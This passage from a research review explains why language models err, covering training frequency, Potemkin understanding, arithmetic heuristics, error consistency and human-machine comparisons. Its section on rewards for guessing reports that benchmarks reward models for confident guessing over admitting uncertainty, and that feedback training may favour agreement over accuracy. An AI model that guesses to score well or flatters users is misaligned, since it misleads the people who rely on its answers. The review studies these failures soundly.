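where π is how often its task appears and λ is how much the feature reduces the error on that task. The network keeps the features with the highest utility. Suppose a rule has λ = 1 but its task makes up only 0.25% of the training data. Its utility is 0.0025. A minor detail with λ = 0.02 in a task that makes up 25% of the data has a utility of 0.005, so a small network would keep the detail and lose the rule.

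A larger network has room for what it learns from both common text and rare examples. It also retains more from each rare example. A small network loses much of what it learned from one rare example before the next arrives, because updates from common text overwrite it. One experiment tested this by keeping the total number of examples the same but delivering them in widely spaced groups. Models learned the task less well when the gaps were longer.

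If this explanation is right, models should make fewer errors as they grow, and improve last on the rarest rules. Rising scores on tests such as SimpleBench fit this prediction. The explanation also suggests that adding examples of a rare rule could be cheaper than building a larger model. But the largest model in the experiment was tiny by current standards, and the tasks were artificial. The experiment also measured whether a model learned a task at all, not which of two patterns it follows when they conflict.

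Other recent tests show that frequency still matters, though unevenly. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested whether models could distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. With rarer words, average accuracy on one kind of passive sentence fell from 80% to 66%, but accuracy on causative sentences stayed at about 74%. If the models simply lacked the grammar of rare words, accuracy would probably have fallen on both. *CreativityBench* (2026) requires models to find new uses for objects, and models did much better when the use was fairly common than when it was highly unusual.

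However, frequency has a serious weakness as an explanation of the car-wash error. People normally drive to a car wash, so text about car washes should favor driving. The error occurs only if the association between short distances and walking is stronger, and the theory doesn't predict which association will be stronger. Outsiders can't check by counting examples for most leading models because the training text isn't public. If researchers choose the relevant pattern only after seeing the answer, they can use frequency to explain almost any result.

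### Following invented rules

"Stochastic parrot" is a critical term for a system that repeats patterns in text without regard to meaning. If models could only repeat common patterns, they should fail when an instruction calls for text unlike anything in their training data. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented languages in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They described the rules in ordinary English, gave no examples, and collected 50 outputs per rule from GPT-4o, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off.

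One experiment tested GPT-4o with letter pairs that are rare in English. When the prompt listed the pairs but asked for an ordinary English story, they made up a median of 0.2% of the letter pairs in the output. When the prompt described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, the share rose to 57%. GPT-4o's use of the pairs therefore depended on the instructions, so it was not just copying unusual text from the prompt.

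In another experiment, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb to each verb in a story. When the instructions also said the added verb should be unrelated in meaning, all five model versions chose less closely related verbs. This goes against ordinary writing, where neighboring verbs tend to be related.

The hardest rules required translation into a language written mostly in numbers and punctuation, and the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with thinking had a median similarity of 0.65 to the answer key and was sometimes exactly right. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo-2 and Llama-3 scored zero. All four had done better than chance on a translation task that used letters and had about 15 rules, only two fewer than this one. Zimmerman and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the unfamiliar form of the answer.

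These results are strong evidence against the view that models only reproduce surface patterns. But McCoy and colleagues made the weaker claim that common patterns affect accuracy, and the sharp drop on the unfamiliar script supports it. The experiments also specify which rule to follow, whereas someone asking about a car wash does not mention a rule. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that models may have the knowledge they need but lack control over which kind of pattern determines the answer.

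### Defining a concept and misusing it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar gap between knowing a rule and applying it. In its main example, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and recognizes the error when asked. A person who could explain the scheme would be unlikely to make that mistake.

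The name comes from Potemkin villages, facades built to look like real settlements. Exams work for people, the researchers argue, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. They call a minimal set of questions that excludes all of those misunderstandings a keystone. More formally, an interpretation *f* of a concept labels each possible example as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. If *F*ₕ contains all the interpretations people might have, then *S* is a keystone when

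$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = f^*$$

A model has Potemkin understanding of a concept if it misunderstands the concept but correctly answers a set of questions that people get entirely right only when they understand it. This is possible only if models misunderstand concepts in ways that people do not.

The researchers treated a correct definition as a sign of understanding. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to identify examples of the concepts, produce their own, and edit text so that it did or didn't fit a concept. The Potemkin rate measures how often a model failed at these tasks after defining the concept correctly. The researchers also asked each model, in a separate conversation, to judge an example it had produced.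 The incoherence score measures how often the model's judgment didn't match its original answer.

| Model | Potemkin rate, identifying | Potemkin rate, producing | Potemkin rate, editing | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
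| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

The scores for identifying examples are twice the error rate. Guessing would be right half the time, so a score of 1 means no better than chance. GPT-4o's score of 0.53 therefore means that it got about 27% of these questions wrong, not 53%. The incoherence scores use the same scale.

The measure also has no proper human comparison. To address the concern that the tasks may be too hard, Mancoridis and colleagues show mistakes that, in their view, people who understood the concept would not make. But many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would struggle to write one. Without testing people, the study can't show that such failures are specific to models. Some of the questions about psychological biases also depend on judgment, because they rely on behavioral scientists' labels of posts from a Reddit forum.

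Another objection is that one definition is too weak a test of understanding. A teacher would want to see a student use the quadratic formula before concluding that the student understood it. When the researchers also required several correct uses of a concept before counting it as understood, performance on further questions improved only modestly. This answers the objection well, but it doesn't make up for the missing human comparison.

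Mancoridis and colleagues interpret the failures as a sign that models represent the same concept in conflicting ways. DeepSeek-R1's results don't fit this well. Its judgments contradicted its own examples only about 2% of the time, compared with about 32% for GPT-4o, but it misidentified examples nearly as often as GPT-4o did. DeepSeek-R1 may have represented some concepts consistently but incorrectly.

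The researchers also estimated a general Potemkin rate of 0.62 by having models write, answer and grade their own questions. They call it a lower bound because a model may fail to notice its own mistakes. However, some of the counted failures are correct answers that the model later marked wrong. In the paper's example, the model correctly works out that two people are third cousins and then rejects that answer. This shows inconsistency, but one grading error is weak evidence that the model misunderstands what a cousin is.

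Potemkin understanding describes a gap between knowing and doing but doesn't explain its cause. It predicts that a model's ability to state a rule is a poor guide to whether it will use the rule correctly. The car-wash error is different because the question never names the rule, and the models in CORE-100 nearly always applied the constraint once the question stated it. *CreativityBench* provides limited evidence of a similar effect. Adding other objects with similar uses often raised scores, possibly because they hinted at the use the model needed.

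### Rewards for guessing

Models may also answer wrongly because their developers reward them for answering. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare them to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If a student has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

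A blank answer scores zero, so guessing has a higher expected score whenever the guess could be right. For example, randomly guessing a stranger's birthday has an expected score of 1/365.

Counting only correct answers can make a model that guesses look better than one that admits it doesn't know. Suppose a cautious model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and says it doesn't know the other 20. A second model is identical except that it guesses on those 20 and gets five right. It scores 85, although it has given 15 wrong answers. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the second model would score 70 and the cautious model would still score 80.

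Kalai and colleagues propose telling models to answer only if their confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of one point, and a threshold of 90% requires nine. (The paper gives a penalty of two points for 75%, but its formula gives three.) At the 90% threshold, the random guess at a birthday has an expected score of about −9.

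Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for saying "I don't know". Developers who train models to do well on such tests therefore have a reason to discourage that answer. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made a model less likely to abstain. If this explanation is right, changing the penalty should also change the behavior. It did in Yang and Wang's test, where a nine-point penalty made one Claude model more accurate and another far too cautious.

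The argument depends on a model being able to estimate how likely it is to be right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models often can. However, Kalai and colleagues note that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely after initial training but less closely after reinforcement learning.

This explanation works best for questions that a model can't answer, such as what dose to give a dog whose weight isn't stated. It works less well for the car wash question, which gave models enough information to answer, so they had no need to abstain. Some of the models that Li and colleagues tested strongly favored walking before they wrote any reasoning. A model that is 95% confident in a wrong answer would still give it under a nine-point penalty, since 95% is above the threshold. The paper's claim about training also rests on a mathematical argument and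 a survey of tests, not on a comparison of models trained under different scoring rules.

Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors on easy questions to other causes. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three *D*s, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and found one. They regard V3 as a poor model for counting letters. They also suggest that models may fail when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, because the question is unlike most of their training data.

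Training on human feedback may also favor agreement over accuracy. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* summarizes evidence that people prefer responses that agree with them. This preference could contribute to the false proofs in BrokenMath. The same paper cites a proof that no language model can be free of false answers on every possible question. That proof has little bearing on easy questions, because it does not show that a model must get any particular question wrong. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could avoid false answers altogether by using a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise saying "I don't know".

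### Small rules inside a model

The explanations so far rest mostly on what models write. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) instead examined the internal computation of four models, including Llama-3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, during simple arithmetic. They wanted to know whether the models used a general method, like the column addition taught in school, or had memorized the answers.

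Nikankin and colleagues found neither. One neuron, a single unit in the network, became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, as in 226 − 68 = 158, and it slightly raised the probability of every number in that range. Other neurons responded to other patterns in the numbers. For example, if another neuron favored answers ending in 8, the two together would leave 158, 168 and 178, and further patterns could single out 158. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rough rules that are unreliable separately but usually give the right answer together.

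To find the important parts of a network, the researchers ran it on one calculation, such as 226 − 68, and replaced the activity of a single part with its activity during another, such as 21 + 17. They considered a part important if this changed the answer a lot. The parts they identified in the smaller Llama model accounted for 96% of its performance on the calculations. In each later layer, about 200 neurons (1.5%) were enough. They matched 91% of the most important neurons to a recognizable pattern.

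A model built this way would be accurate on ordinary cases but fail when its rough rules combined badly. The car-wash error seems similar, with "short distances favor walking" as one of the rules, but the researchers didn't look for such a rule. The models they studied had been trained only to predict text, and did calculations with only two numbers, each a single token. They answered immediately, whereas a reasoning model can work through a problem in writing. The researchers also located the important parts of the model using calculations that it got right.

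The study therefore shows that a model can reach correct answers without a general method. It doesn't show that models answer everyday questions in the same way, or that they can't learn a general method for other tasks. To test the idea on the car-wash question, researchers would have to find the neurons that respond to distance and to the trip's purpose, then change their activity and see whether the answer changed.

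### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Errors can also be separated by how they behave when a model tries again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used a standard statistical decomposition:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the part of the error that remains when one averages over many attempts, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one with probability *q*. Scoring a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the decomposition is

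$$\underbrace{1-q}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-q)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{q(1-q)}_{\text{variance}}$$

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. A model that always misses the same two of ten questions has an error-incoherence of 0%. A model with an independent 20% chance of missing each question has the same average accuracy, but variance accounts for 0.16 of its 0.2 error on each question, so its error-incoherence is 80%.

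The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. When the models reasoned for longer, their errors became less consistent. This was partly because harder questions take more reasoning, but even among answers to the same question, longer ones had more varied errors, though they were about as accurate as shorter ones. Giving models a larger reasoning budget made their errors somewhat more consistent, so long reasoning may accompany inconsistent errors without causing them.

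Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. If the result for easy questions holds more widely, repeated sampling should become less useful as models improve, because the remaining errors will be mostly systematic. Claude Opus 4.6 showed this pattern in CORE-100, where its few errors recurred on nearly every attempt.

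Part of this trend may come from the measure. In the two-answer example, error-incoherence on a single question is

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{1-q} = q$$

which is the same as accuracy. A model that goes from never answering a hard question correctly to answering it correctly half the time has clearly improved, but its error-incoherence has risen from zero to 50%. So less consistent errors on hard questions can be a sign of progress.

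Wrong answer keys could produce the trend on easy questions. They make a correct model look consistently wrong, and they account for more of the remaining errors as real mistakes disappear. This is a real possibility because the comparison of model sizes used MMLU, a general-knowledge test that other researchers have since revised. The decomposition also can't identify the cause of a consistent error, since a common association, a reward for guessing and a faulty key can all appear as bias.

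### Comparing human and machine errors

Explanations based on how language models learn would be less convincing if people, who learn differently, made the same mistakes. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared people's and language models' answers to ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The answers came from more than 1,700 people, from Qwen3.5-27B, and from GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort.

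To find out what rule might have led to a wrong answer, the researchers started with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly and had a language model propose small edits to it. They kept an edited program only if its output matched the wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched squares in larger grids. They found a matching program for about half of the human errors and between 51% and 63% of the machine errors, depending on the model and its reasoning effort.

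In one puzzle, the correct rule is to color the odd shape out red and the others blue. Many people instead colored the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. As in the car-wash error, a prominent feature takes the place of the one that matters. Using the wrong feature was the most common type of error for both people and Qwen3.5-27B, accounting for 45% of the human errors that the programs could reproduce and 64% of the model's.

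Both people and models also tended to use rules that were simpler than the correct one. For GPT-OSS-120B, the programs that reproduced its errors were 29% shorter than comparison programs at low reasoning effort and 19% shorter at high effort. Its accuracy rose from 25% at low effort to 72% at high effort. LeGris and colleagues suggest that both people and models settle for a rule that seems good enough instead of checking it against all the evidence. If so, some errors persist because further checking takes effort, and models should make fewer of them when they can check more. This is hard to reconcile with reasoning rigidity, where models considered the changed condition at length and still returned to the familiar solution.

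The errors of more accurate models were also more systematic. Using the wrong feature accounted for 43% of GPT-OSS-120B's reproduced errors at low effort and 62% at high effort, while errors with no recognizable pattern became less common. This resembles Hägele and colleagues' result for easy questions, although the two studies define a systematic error differently.

The similarity between people and models is limited, since they mostly struggled with different puzzles. The correlation between human and machine success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between the machine configurations. The method may also miss some kinds of error, because its edits could shorten a program but not lengthen it. The researchers allowed for this when they compared program lengths, but wrong answers based on overly complicated rules could still be among the half they could not reproduce.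 A program that reproduces a wrong answer shows one rule that could have produced it, but the person or model may have reached that answer another way.
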